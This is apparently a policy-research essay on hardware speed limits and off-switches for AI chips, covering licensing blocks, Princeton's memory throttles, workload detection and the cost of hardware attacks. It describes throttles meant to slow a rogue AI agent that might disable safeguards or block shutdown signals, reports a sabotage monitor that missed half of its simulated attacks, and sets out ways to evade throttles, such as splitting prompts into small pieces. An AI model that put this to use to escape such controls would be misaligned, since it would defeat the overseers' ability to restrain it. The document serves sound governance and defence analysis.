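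A limit on bytes per second would slow decode more effectively than a limit on cycles per second. An H100 restricted to a tenth of its memory bandwidth could produce at most about 5 tokens per second, instead of 48, for a single user of the 70-billion-weight model in the H20 comparison.

### Off-switches spread across the chip

A single flaw can defeat a licence check in firmware, just as one firmware flaw let hackers remove most of the limits on the CMP 170HX. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into the silicon instead. Each block controls a minor but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data, and stops controlling it when the block's licence runs out, which makes the chip's results unusable. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

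Each block keeps its own allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on and, once renewed, falls by one with every operation. To renew it, the block generates a random number, and the issuer signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into the circuit, so the chip holds no secret for an attacker to steal.

Since every licence answers a new request from the chip, the issuer could limit how much work a chip does over time without relying on a clock on the chip, because the issuer can use its own. The chip could still work in bursts unless the issuer sent very small licences very often. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which already comes to about 23,000 licences per second.

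Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Adding 10,000 blocks to a chip the size of the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would take up about 0.5 percent of its area. The chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and Petrie acknowledges that even this might worry operators who keep their data centres isolated from outside networks.

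Having thousands of blocks protects against attacks that have to defeat each one separately, but not against a flaw in their shared design or the theft of the issuer's key. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and several types of block on each chip.

One type would use no cryptography. It would store 10,000 secret bits and accept only licences containing the particular bits that the block had requested. Each licence would reveal 50 bits, so about 100 licences over five years would reveal up to half of the secret. By then, an attacker would need about a year to guess a valid licence at one attempt per second.

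The design has not been built. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the chip's layout and warns that faulty ones could stop legitimate work. Even once designed, chips with these blocks would take years to replace the ones already in use.

### What current chips lack

Some chips already have parts of a licensing system. Petrie (2024) inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 can verify its firmware, reject outdated versions and store a minimum version number securely. It is unclear how much secure memory is left for recording licences. Petrie roughly estimated that a reasonably robust firmware-based licensing system would take six months to develop, and expected it to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter because it would not have to recognise particular workloads.

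Measuring the chip's use reliably is a bigger problem. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* reports that an H100's host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The chip also has no tamper-evident log and no built-in way to limit its rate of use while protecting the user's privacy. The owner can override its adjustable clock and power limits.

Ansari compares three ways to build a more trustworthy meter. Adapting the existing counters would cost the least, but Ansari would use them mainly to regulate cooperative companies. The second option puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Ansari prefers this for international agreements, although the processor would be a single point of failure and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The third option, Petrie's blocks,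 avoids the single point of failure, but the blocks are spread across the chip with no common barrier to protect them.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to make on-chip controls secure enough. Ansari cites another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If both estimates are right, a project that started now would take five and a half to eight years.

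Monfared and colleagues tested a method that uses an outside computer instead of a meter in the chip. The computer sends the GPU puzzles that require a known amount of computation or memory, and times the answers. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answers arrive late. On an Nvidia T4, an older and smaller chip than the H100, a language model that used about 9 GB of memory delayed the answers more than one that used about 2 GB.

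Monfared and colleagues intend the puzzles to measure use, not to enforce a limit. In principle, a regulator could still slow AI work by setting harder puzzles, which take up more of the GPU. But the GPU would waste electricity on them, and an owner could have another GPU of the same model solve them instead.

### Intel On Demand and IBM mainframes

According to Ansari, the RAND report compared its licences to Intel On Demand, which it described as commercially viable. Intel offered this service on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could buy a one-time licence to switch on selected features already built into the chip, such as accelerators for particular tasks, or pay according to use.

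Intel's pay-as-you-go chip licensing did not last. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the project's public code repository was archived in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors also lack the service, and suggests that Intel probably dropped it because it was unpopular.

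Intel had faced similar opposition about 15 years earlier, when it sold activation codes that unlocked extra cache and other features on a desktop processor. Buyers generally expect to use everything in the hardware they paid for, according to TechRadar.

IBM has had more success with its mainframes, large computers for business. IBM (2025) traces its "sub-capacity" processors, which it sets to run below full speed, to 2005. In the z16 generation, one series runs at 66 percent of full speed and another at 43 percent. These slower processors appealed to smaller customers, who were particularly sensitive to the higher hardware and software costs of extra capacity.

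Customers can also raise the limit. IBM's *z/OS Capacity Provisioning* describes how the system can raise a processor's speed level or activate more processors if the machine has a suitable "On/Off Capacity on Demand" record. On the z16, another type of record lets customers activate capacity at a backup site before a predicted disaster such as a hurricane, according to IBM Redbooks. IBM still offers capacity on demand, and its *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) covers the z17.

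Some mainframe customers also set their own limits. IBM can base software fees on the processor use of one partition, a section of the mainframe that runs its own operating system, instead of on the capacity of the whole machine. Customers can cap the hourly processor use of a partition or group of partitions, and IBM's system software enforces the cap. The cap limits processor use regardless of the workload, but customers have no reason to attack it because it keeps their fees down.

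Customers have only slightly more reason to get around IBM's speed levels. A customer that needs more speed can buy it, so breaking the limit would save at most the price of the upgrade. It might also damage the customer's relationship with a supplier whose software and support it needs. An AI company under a legal speed limit could not pay to have it lifted, and might gain far more by breaking it.

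The blogger struct (2024) compares AI chip licensing to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts the copying of films and games. DRM is much closer to an AI speed limit than IBM's arrangement with its customers is, because DRM has to work on a device whose owner may want to defeat it.

Some customers might accept licensing, despite the risk of a remote shutdown, if it let them buy chips that would otherwise be forbidden. After delivery they would have less reason to cooperate, unless they wanted to buy more chips or needed the maker's support.

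## Princeton's design for throttling AI inside the memory system

A licensing scheme needs a circuit that slows the chip when its license runs out. In July 2026, Ma and three colleagues at Princeton University published designs for four such circuits. Each restricts part of a GPU's memory system and works the same way whatever program is running. Nobody has built them, but in simulations one slowed prefill by up to 80 percent while barely affecting decode, and another mainly slowed decode.

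The Princeton group wants a way to slow an AI agent that may be acting against its operator's wishes. Such an agent might have enough access to its host computer to disable software safeguards. Shutting down the chip would stop the agent but also every other program on it, which is hard to justify if nobody is sure that the agent is dangerous. A throttle is a milder response that forces the agent either to take longer over the same work, which gives people time to investigate, or to use a smaller model. Unlike Aguirre's permanent cap, the throttling circuits would normally be off, but a regulator could make the cap permanent by requiring chip makers to fix the circuits at one level.

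### Cache and shared memory

A GPU keeps a model's weights in DRAM, which holds a lot of data but supplies it more slowly than the arithmetic units can process it. Nvidia's GPUs therefore also have smaller, faster stores on the processor itself. The L2 cache automatically keeps copies of recently used data for the whole chip. Each group of cores also has its own "shared memory", which normally only that group can use, and the program decides what to put there. The H100 NVL, a version of the H100, has 60 MB of L2 cache and 132 groups of cores with up to 228 KB of shared memory each, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026).

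Prefill speed depends on the size of the cache because prefill multiplies large matrices, and different groups of cores repeatedly need the same blocks of numbers. If a block is no longer in the cache, the chip has to fetch it from DRAM again. Decode reuses much less data, so a smaller cache hardly affects it. Memory delays slow decode directly, though, because the chip has little arithmetic to do while it waits. During prefill, the chip usually has other calculations to do in the meantime.

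### How the four throttles work

Ma and colleagues adapted the throttles from circuits that processors already use for other purposes, so that chip makers could add them cheaply. Each throttle has several levels, and the chip can switch between them in one clock cycle.

The first throttle shrinks the L2 cache. Every address in DRAM belongs to one of the cache's sets, and each set in the simulated chip has 16 places, called ways, where the data can go. The throttle stops the cache from putting new data in some of the ways. At the harshest level, only two of the 16 remain open. Intel's server processors use a similar method to divide a cache between programs.

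Another throttle delays each request to the L2 cache by a fixed number of cycles. A third limits how often the cache can send data back. The fourth acts inside each group of cores, where shared memory has 32 banks that can each normally serve one request per cycle. It makes several banks take turns, so at the harshest level the 32 banks together handle only four requests per cycle. This idea comes from *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), an undergraduate thesis by a member of the group.

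The limit on cache responses is a small token bucket, the method that could also enforce a speed written into a licence. Each of the cache's 40 banks has its own limiter, which works as follows:

1. A counter goes up by one every clock cycle.
2. When it reaches a chosen number C, the limiter issues one credit and the counter starts again.
3. The bank can send a response only if it has a credit, and sending the response uses up the credit.
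4. If data arrives when there is no credit, it waits in a buffer.

The limiter can save only one credit, so in any t cycles:

responses ≤ 1 + t ÷ C

With C set to 4, a bank can send at most 251 responses in 1,000 cycles. A saved credit lets a response leave at once. In a simpler circuit that opened a gate every fourth cycle, a response that just missed its turn would have to wait for the next one. The limiter counts the chip's own clock cycles, so a legal limit in bytes per second would also need a limit on clock speed.

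### What the simulations found

Ma and colleagues used AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, with settings based on Nvidia's A100. They ran matrix multiplications and attention calculations with the dimensions of the language models DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They chose two representative multiplications for detailed tests, one for the prefill of a 4,096-token prompt and one for decode with a batch of 128 users. The software came from CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of highly optimised routines.

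The Princeton researchers tried ten restrictions and kept four. The table shows those four and three of the rejected ones, with each resource cut to an eighth or each delay increased eightfold.

| Restriction | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cache ways | 80% | 3% | Yes |
| Added cache delay | 3% | 80% | Yes |
| Fewer cache responses | 66% | 19% | Yes |
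| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | Yes |
| Slower on-chip network clock | 87% | 59% | No |
| Slower L2 cache clock | 70% | 30% | No |
| Slower DRAM clock | 60% | 68% | No |

The group rejected slower clocks, despite their strong effect, because they would slow too many other programs. It also rejected shrinking the cache by removing whole sets instead of ways. Changing the number of sets changes which data compete for the same places, so removing more sets sometimes reduced performance less than removing fewer.

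Ma and colleagues estimated the effect on a complete model by adding up the simulated times of its main matrix multiplications and attention. The results for all three models followed the same pattern as the two representative multiplications. The only measurements from a real A100 were those used to choose these two multiplications.

### Circuit size and settling time

Chip designers can measure the size of such circuits in flip-flops, which each store one bit. The throttle on cache ways needs 5,120 flip-flops (16 ways × 8 levels × 40 banks). The response limiter needs 10,400, mostly for a 256-bit buffer in each bank. The shared-memory throttle needs none because it only changes how the chip schedules existing requests. These additions are tiny on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

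The estimate of 10,680 flip-flops for the added cache delay looks too low because it includes a buffer for only one request per bank. At the longest delay of 1,600 cycles, each bank could then accept only about one request every 1,600 cycles, which should severely slow prefill as well as decode. To match the simulation, in which prefill lost only 3 percent, each bank would need room for all the requests that arrive during the delay. If one arrived at each bank every cycle, the 40 banks would have to hold about 16 million bits, or 2 MB. That might still be practical, but it would be a much bigger change to the chip.

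The throttles take effect quickly. In the prefill test, speed settled within about 5,000 cycles of a cut to shared-memory ports and 5,000 to 7,000 cycles of a cut to cache responses. Closing cache ways took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed ways remains usable until the program moves on to other data. The paper converts this to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. Detection would take far longer, typically about 3 seconds with Kimpson's current monitor.

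### Effects on other programs

Ma and colleagues also tested six programs from Nvidia's CUDA Samples, a collection of example code that includes scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The memory throttles slowed these programs much less than the language-model work the throttles targeted, except for FDTD3d, which repeatedly updates each point on a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours. FDTD3d relies on shared memory, so the cut to shared-memory ports slowed it too. Disabling some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly all the programs.

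Six example programs at their default settings are a small sample. A scientific program that multiplies large matrices would probably slow down as much as prefill does, since the cache handles matrices the same way whatever they are for. The throttles also slow dangerous and harmless AI alike. On a data-centre chip that runs mostly language models, innocent users are likely to be running the work that the throttles slow most.

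### Batch sizes, long conversations and experts

The throttles act on patterns of memory use, which an operator can change. Ma and colleagues varied the number of tokens in one matrix multiplication from 128 to 4,096. Added cache delay worked best on small multiplications, while the other three throttles worked best on large ones. The change occurred between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

An operator could exploit this by processing a long prompt in pieces of 128 tokens. The chip would fetch the weights again for each piece, but with 16-bit weights it would still perform about 128 operations per byte. By the roofline model, an H100 NVL could then reach about 60 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. If having fewer cache ways affected the H100 NVL as it affected the simulated chip, processing the whole prompt at once would run at only 20 percent of normal speed, so the operator would do much better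 with small pieces.

Mixture-of-experts models may split their work into smaller multiplications even when the operator isn't trying to evade the throttle. The Princeton estimate treats each model's feed-forward layer as one block that every token passes through. In most layers of the real DeepSeek-V3, however, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so a 4,096-token prompt gives each expert an average of only 128 tokens. Unless the operator combined several prompts, the multiplications inside the experts would be more like those in the decode test than those in the prefill test.

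Decode has a similar weak point, because added cache delay slows attention much less than matrix multiplication. That made little difference in the tests, where conversations averaged 2,048 tokens and attention took only a small part of the time. But attention takes longer as a conversation grows. If attention took half the decode time and the delay did not slow it at all, making everything else five times slower would triple the total time, reducing decode speed by 67 percent instead of 80.

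The tests used batches of at least 128 users, so they do not show how throttling affects a single stream of tokens. This gap is important for a cap meant to limit how fast one copy of an AI can reason.

### Combining throttles

The paper proposes using several throttles at once to counter changes in batch size. For example, if one throttle reduced the number of cache ways and another added cache delay, an operator who processed a prompt in small pieces to avoid the first would still be slowed by the second.

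Ma and colleagues tested pairs of restrictions, setting each one to roughly halve the speed on its own. They scored each pair by comparing the combined slowdown with what two independent restrictions would cause. In terms of running time, the score is:

score = log((T₁₂ × T₀) ÷ (T₁ × T₂))

T₀ is the running time without restrictions, T₁ and T₂ are the times with one restriction, and T₁₂ is the time with both. A score of zero means that two restrictions that each halve the speed together leave a quarter of it. A positive score means that they leave less. (The paper puts performance in the formula instead of running time, which would reverse the sign.)

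Most pairs of restrictions slowed the multiplications less than they would have if their effects were independent, because once one part of the memory system is the bottleneck, slowing another adds little. A few pairs slowed them more than that. In prefill, fewer cache ways combined strongly with slower DRAM, because a smaller cache leads to more DRAM requests. In decode, a slower DRAM clock combined strongly with a narrower connection to DRAM. Both examples restrict DRAM, which none of the four throttles the group designed does. The group tested pairs only on the two representative multiplications, so it is unclear how much speed an operator could recover by using a size between them.

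### Whether new software could recover the speed

Ma and colleagues argue that rewriting software would recover little speed, because the CUTLASS routines already divide work efficiently and, after a deep cut, the restricted resource becomes the bottleneck however the program is written. If an AI switched to a simpler model instead, the throttle would have achieved its purpose. The argument is reasonable, but the team did not test it by optimising software for the throttled chip.

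A programmer could try several workarounds. An H100 NVL limited to an eighth of its L2 cache would have 7.5 MB left, but its groups of cores have about 30 MB of shared memory in total. Software that kept more data there would depend less on the cache, although existing routines already use much of this space. Added delay slows a program less if the program requests data earlier and has more requests waiting at once. If the throttle on cache ways switches on while a program is running, the cache puts no new data in the closed ways, but the program can keep using data already there. It could therefore fill those ways in advance with data it needs often.

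Owners of the CMP 170HX got around its slowed arithmetic by using other instructions, which shows why throttles need to be tested for workarounds. The Princeton throttles leave fewer workarounds because almost all data from DRAM has to pass through the L2 cache. But finding one may no longer take much human effort. The 2026 programme of ISCA, a computer architecture conference, lists a paper from Meta about AI agents that write low-level code for different kinds of AI chips.

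### Who switches the throttle on

The Princeton design leaves the decision to slow a chip to some other system. Ma and colleagues suggest that the chip could judge the AI's behaviour itself, which would require a much better understanding of how models work internally. They also suggest that a trusted authority could send a signed message, which the chip would check with circuits like the security blocks Petrie proposed.

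A signature stops an attacker from forging the message but not from blocking it, and the paper acknowledges that both an AI and its human allies might try to block it. If the chip instead needed a licence to run at full speed, blocking messages would only slow it down. However, a network fault or a careless issuer could then slow innocent users' chips.

The authority would also have to know when to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its automated monitoring for sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed half in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A throttle triggered by such a monitor would often stay off when needed.

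The threat model assumes that an attacker may have physical access to the chip but cannot alter its circuits. This excludes attacks like the one that burned extra fuses on the CMP 170HX. The assumption is more plausible when the attacker is an AI agent in a guarded data centre than when it is the chip's owner.

### Detecting workloads or limiting everyone

A throttle based on workload detection, like Nvidia's mining limiter, has to identify what a program is doing. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need protected, signed readings and a way to verify the monitoring software. An outside power probe avoids forged readings, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that it would probably require the regulator to monitor continuously on site.

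A workload-agnostic throttle needs none of this, and disguising a program does not help evade it. But its designer has to know which physical resource the targeted work depends on, and that resource can change as operators adopt models that use memory differently.

The two approaches also spread the cost differently. With detection, innocent users lose speed only when the detector makes a mistake:

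average loss to innocent users = false-alarm rate × speed lost during a false alarm

At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, a detection-triggered throttle that removed 80 percent of a chip's speed would slow innocent users by an average of 2.4 percent. A permanent limit on every program would be better for them on average only if it slowed their programs by less than that. The Princeton throttles might meet that condition for some graphics or scientific programs, but not for a company running a harmless chatbot. With detection, though, most innocent users would lose no speed, while a few would lose most of it, possibly for as long as they ran the same program.

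Detection can also fail without anyone noticing. When Kimpson used recordings of idle time only to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms. A regulator could catch this fault by running known training as a test, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of it. The same test would not reveal every corrupted recording. When training included in the threshold recordings made the monitor miss a disguised run, the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of undisguised training. Leaving idle time out of the recordings of permitted work altogether caused a more obvious fault. The monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle, so an operator would complain and the regulator could fix the problem.

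A limit that applies to all workloads alike is easier to check, because an inspector can run a standard program, measure its speed and compare the result with the permitted level. The test would show whether the limit was on, but not whether specially written software could run faster.

The limit could also be part of the chip's basic design. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), the latter a member of the group that designed the four throttles, argue in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* that policymakers could specify architectural features for gaming chips that would make them inherently poor at AI. In their study, such features combined with the usual performance measures predicted a chip's actual speed much better than theoretical arithmetic speed alone. But designers can still gain speed within a limit, as the best designs that complied with existing export rules were 27 percent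 faster at decode and 4 percent faster at prefill than a restricted chip used for comparison.

Under either approach, an operator could still make up the lost speed with more chips. If a workload-agnostic throttle removed 80 percent of each chip's speed, the operator would need five times as many. If the throttle relied on detection, an operator who escaped it might need fewer, about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many at the training speeds that Gargiulo and Kulp measured for their disguises.

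Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining the two approaches by classifying all the work on a chip and automatically applying hardware limits where the rules require them. The Princeton throttles would suit this because they have several levels, so the chip could respond to a doubtful result with a small cut in speed and save the deepest cut for cases a person had checked. At the same false-alarm rate, a first cut of 20 percent would slow innocent users by an average of only 0.6 percent. It would also make most disguises pointless, since every disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by more than 20 percent. But a dangerous AI would keep running at four-fifths of its normal speed until somebody confirmed the alarm.

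## Physical attacks on secure hardware and what they cost

The Princeton throttles would slow a chip only as long as nobody altered its circuits. Whether such an attack is worthwhile for an owner depends on what it costs, how many chips it unlocks and how much speed each chip regains.

It also depends on how much the owner fears being caught. Aarne and others distinguish three settings in their 2024 CNAS report about on-chip controls, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same three. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered. An AI company that could lose customers and suppliers would usually attack covertly, while a state that had abandoned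 an agreement might attack openly.

### Attacks on server memory for under $1,000

Confidential computing shields a customer's data from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the memory that the customer's programs use. It also signs an attestation, a statement identifying the chip and the software it is running, so that the customer can check the machine remotely. A regulator could use attestation to confirm that a chip was running firmware with a speed limit.

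In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on these protections. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The table's figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, a Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the attack. The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The TEE.fail figures come from *TEE.fail*, by the team that developed the attack (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

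| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with older memory | Under €50 | Protected data, without leaving a trace |
| WireTap | Intel servers with older memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with current memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines, and a protected program's signing key from an AMD machine |

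All three attacks require physical access to the server, which its owner already has. Earlier research had put the cost of the attack equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues cut that to about $1,000 or less by buying second-hand parts, and they believe a computer hobbyist could do the same with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Estimates of attack costs can therefore become outdated quickly.

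The equipment is cheap, but its price leaves out the time of the specialists at several universities who worked out the attacks. Later attackers can skip much of that work. The TEE.fail team published the plans for its interposer, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

The chip makers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

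It might not be possible to fix existing processors. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a simpler form of memory encryption, which Intel adopted so that its servers could protect 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Intel indicated that no update could change the encryption circuits in processors it had already sold.

Chipmakers sometimes release fixes for physical attacks that they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released updates to counter one such attack, which could let an attacker run code on the company's security processor, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But an owner trying to remove a speed limit might refuse to install such an update.

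### How TEE.fail deceived Nvidia's attestation

Nvidia's confidential-computing mode depends partly on the server's main processor, which has to be an Intel or AMD model with its own protections. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including interposers that read data from memory, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The TEE.fail attack used an interposer on the main processor's memory and cost so little that it arguably counts as basic.

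Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen Intel key to make an unprotected machine look protected. They also presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. Together, these two techniques let them pass Nvidia's check while running programs without protection.

The attack did not alter a GPU, so it would not remove a speed limit inside one. But it could deceive a regulator who relied on attestation, because an operator might present an attestation from a throttled GPU while doing the work on an unthrottled one. The GPU's own memory would be harder to attack this way because it sits in the same package as the processor, and opening that package is likely to ruin the chip.

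One stolen key can sign false statements for any number of machines. If an operator used it for servers containing 10,000 GPUs, the $1,000 of equipment would cost 10 cents per GPU. Some services that rely on confidential computing have responded by checking where a server is or by accepting only processors on an approved list.

If a regulator kept such a list and rejected any key that appeared on more than one machine, the operator would need a separate key for each of 1,250 eight-GPU servers. At WireTap's 45 minutes per key, extracting them would take about 940 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person, plus the time to install the equipment. The list would make the attack much slower but would not stop a determined company.

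Software attacks are even cheaper. Fabricked, published in 2026, breaks AMD's version of confidential computing and can forge its attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack works every time and needs no physical access. Once someone has written the attack software, using it on another machine costs almost nothing.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Game console makers have long treated the owner as an attacker. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) explains that they sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn their money on games, so piracy can threaten the whole business. Consoles are therefore a better test of whether a speed limit can withstand its owner than servers whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

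A fault attack, a common method against consoles, briefly disturbs a chip so that it makes a mistake, such as skipping a security check. Hackers used one against Microsoft's Xbox 360, according to TechSpot. Kate later used one to burn extra fuses in the CMP 170HX mining card with $8 of equipment.

Microsoft's next console, the Xbox One, resisted attack for about 12 years. It was difficult to break, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, because the first code to run at startup was only about 19 KB long and Microsoft had reviewed it heavily. The chip also varied its timing at random and gave outsiders almost no way to see what it was doing.

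The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's security with a fault attack presented in 2026. With suitable settings, the attack worked about once in 10,000 attempts, and finding reliable settings took millions of restarts. According to Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), it gives complete control of the console, including its security processor. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in the silicon. However, the attack works only on the original model, not the later One S and One X, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*.

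A low success rate would matter less for a data-centre server than for a home console. At one attempt per second, an attack that works once in 10,000 tries takes nearly three hours on average. Even if the owner had to repeat it after every restart, a server that ran for months between restarts would lose little time. The attack on the console also lets researchers decrypt its firmware, which could help them find flaws that can be exploited without hardware work.

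Twelve years would outlast the useful life of most AI chips, but attackers would gain much more from breaking one. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024), in *SoK*, cite Microsoft's Tony Chen on the Xbox One's defences. Microsoft treated every exposed pin on the circuit board as a possible target but did not worry about attacks inside the chip. Those attacks would cost more than several video games, which was enough to rule them out for a console but would not be for a chip that sells for $40,000.

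### Reusable attacks and attacks on every chip

Chris Rohlf (2024), writing as struct, compares chip licensing to DRM and argues that the cost of an attack must grow at least in proportion to the number of chips attacked. An attacker pays only once to find a firmware flaw that every chip shares, and can then use it on all of them. Each additional chip costs more money to attack if it has its own secret key, which the attacker must extract with custom equipment.

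The average cost combines both kinds of expense:

cost per chip = fixed cost ÷ number of chips + cost of each attack

Suppose a company has 10,000 throttled chips. A reusable attack that costs $5 million to develop and almost nothing to apply would cost about $500 per chip. An attack that needs no research but takes $5,000 of skilled work per chip would cost $50 million in total. The reusable attack is cheaper for any company with more than about 1,000 chips.

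To decide whether either is worthwhile, the company can compare it with buying more throttled chips to make up the lost speed:

value of unlocking one chip = price × (1 ÷ share of speed left − 1)

The table uses a price of $40,000 per chip and leaves out electricity and buildings.

| Speed left by the throttle | Extra throttled chips needed for each one | Value of unlocking a chip | Reusable attack, $500 per chip | Separate attacks, $5,000 per chip |
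|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | $4,400 | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 50% | 1 | $40,000 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 10% | 9 | $360,000 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

Making the attacker work on every chip is therefore enough only if the work is expensive. If a throttle cut speed to a tenth, defeating it would have to cost $360,000 per chip before buying more chips became the better choice. Defeating the throttle is worth even more to a company that cannot buy more chips, whether because of a shortage or because the law also limits its fleet.

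Attacking each chip separately is also harder for a company to keep secret. If each attack took a technician a day, 10,000 chips would need about 40 technicians for a year, and any of them might talk. A small team could develop a reusable attack and apply it overnight as what looks like an ordinary update.

For an operator with only 100 chips, the $5 million attack would cost $50,000 per chip, more than the value of removing a throttle that halves a chip's speed. A small company would be better off waiting for someone else to publish or sell the attack. Publishing a method removes most of the fixed cost for everyone else, so hobbyists and academics can greatly weaken a speed limit even if they have little use for the chips themselves.

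Attacks that sometimes destroy the chip are more expensive. If a share q of attempts ruins the chip, the average cost becomes:

cost per unlocked chip = (cost of each attack + q × price) ÷ (1 − q)

If the $5,000 attack ruined 10 percent of the chips, the company would pay $10,000 per unlocked chip. If it ruined 50 percent, the company would pay $50,000, which is too much to remove a throttle to half speed. But if the throttle cut chips to a tenth of full speed, the attack would remain worthwhile until it ruined about 89 percent of them.

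### What a state could add

Most of the attacks so far targeted signals outside the chip or disturbed its power supply. An attacker with more money can alter or probe the silicon itself. Harrison and colleagues explain that this is much harder because a chip's features are a hundred to a million times smaller than those on a circuit board, and the attacker may have to make sense of more than a billion transistors. Many designers disregard such attacks because the reward would not justify the cost, but Harrison and colleagues consider them realistic when the attacker is a state.

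Rohlf likewise expects states to overcome most physical defences if they can buy enough chips to practise on. They could also try to steal the firmware's source code or break into its developers' computers. The iPhone's security processor has held up fairly well against attack, but Rohlf doubts this is a good guide, since an adversary would invest far more in defeating export controls than anyone has in unlocking phones.

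A state can also spread the cost of the research over more chips than any company can. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them were throttled and shared a flaw, a $1 billion programme to find it would cost only $500 per chip. No public source gives the cost of such a programme.

The best defense against a well-funded attacker is to ensure that an attack on one chip reveals as little as possible about others. Harrison and colleagues recommend first using cryptography between the components on a board, so that an attacker who controls the wiring cannot read or change what passes over it and has to work inside a chip. They reviewed more than 50 attacks on circuit boards and concluded that proper design and careful implementation could prevent most of them. But a power cap would still be open to tampering,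 because simple power sensors cannot sign their readings.

### Seals, enclosures and unclonable keys

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a device or touched a protected part. It cannot stop them, so it helps only if an inspector checks it and the owner fears the consequences. CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident first, for places where occasional inspections are possible, and working towards tamper-proof designs in later generations.

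Seals would need to cover more than the AI chip. Battering RAM leaves no trace on an ordinary server. TEE.fail defeated Nvidia's attestation by attacking the main processor's memory, so an inspector who examined only the GPU would have found nothing wrong.

An active enclosure senses an attempt to open it and responds, for example by deleting data or permanently disabling the hardware (O'Gara et al.). IBM has long put such enclosures around security modules, small computers that guard cryptographic keys. An AI chip would be harder to enclose because it draws hundreds of watts and needs cooling and fast connections to other chips. CNAS suggests that academic and commercial laboratories could develop enclosures for high-end chips.

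False alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand mistakenly disabled its chip each year, the owner of 10,000 chips would lose 10 a year, worth $400,000. Deleting only a key might be better, if the maker could then inspect the chip and install a new key. A less sensitive enclosure would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

A physically unclonable function gives each chip a secret based on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody, including the maker, can deliberately reproduce in another chip. The chip can use the secret to prove its identity or to unlock data meant for it alone. A key extracted from one chip would therefore not work in another, and an attacker would have to repeat the extraction on every chip. The function does not protect against a flaw in shared firmware that lets the owner skip the check, and an attacker who can read the key from a chip may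 still be able to copy it into software.

These defences are at different stages of development. Seals and cameras are ordinary products, but it is uncertain how well they work against skilled attackers. Harrison and colleagues found little research on how subtle an attack on a circuit board can be, and they know of no comprehensive study of how manufacturing differences and the environment affect detection. Researchers usually test each method on their own examples, so the methods are hard to compare.

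In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden AI chips. If they had started then, they would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. The attacks of autumn 2025 show that the surrounding server needs hardening too, which may add to the work.

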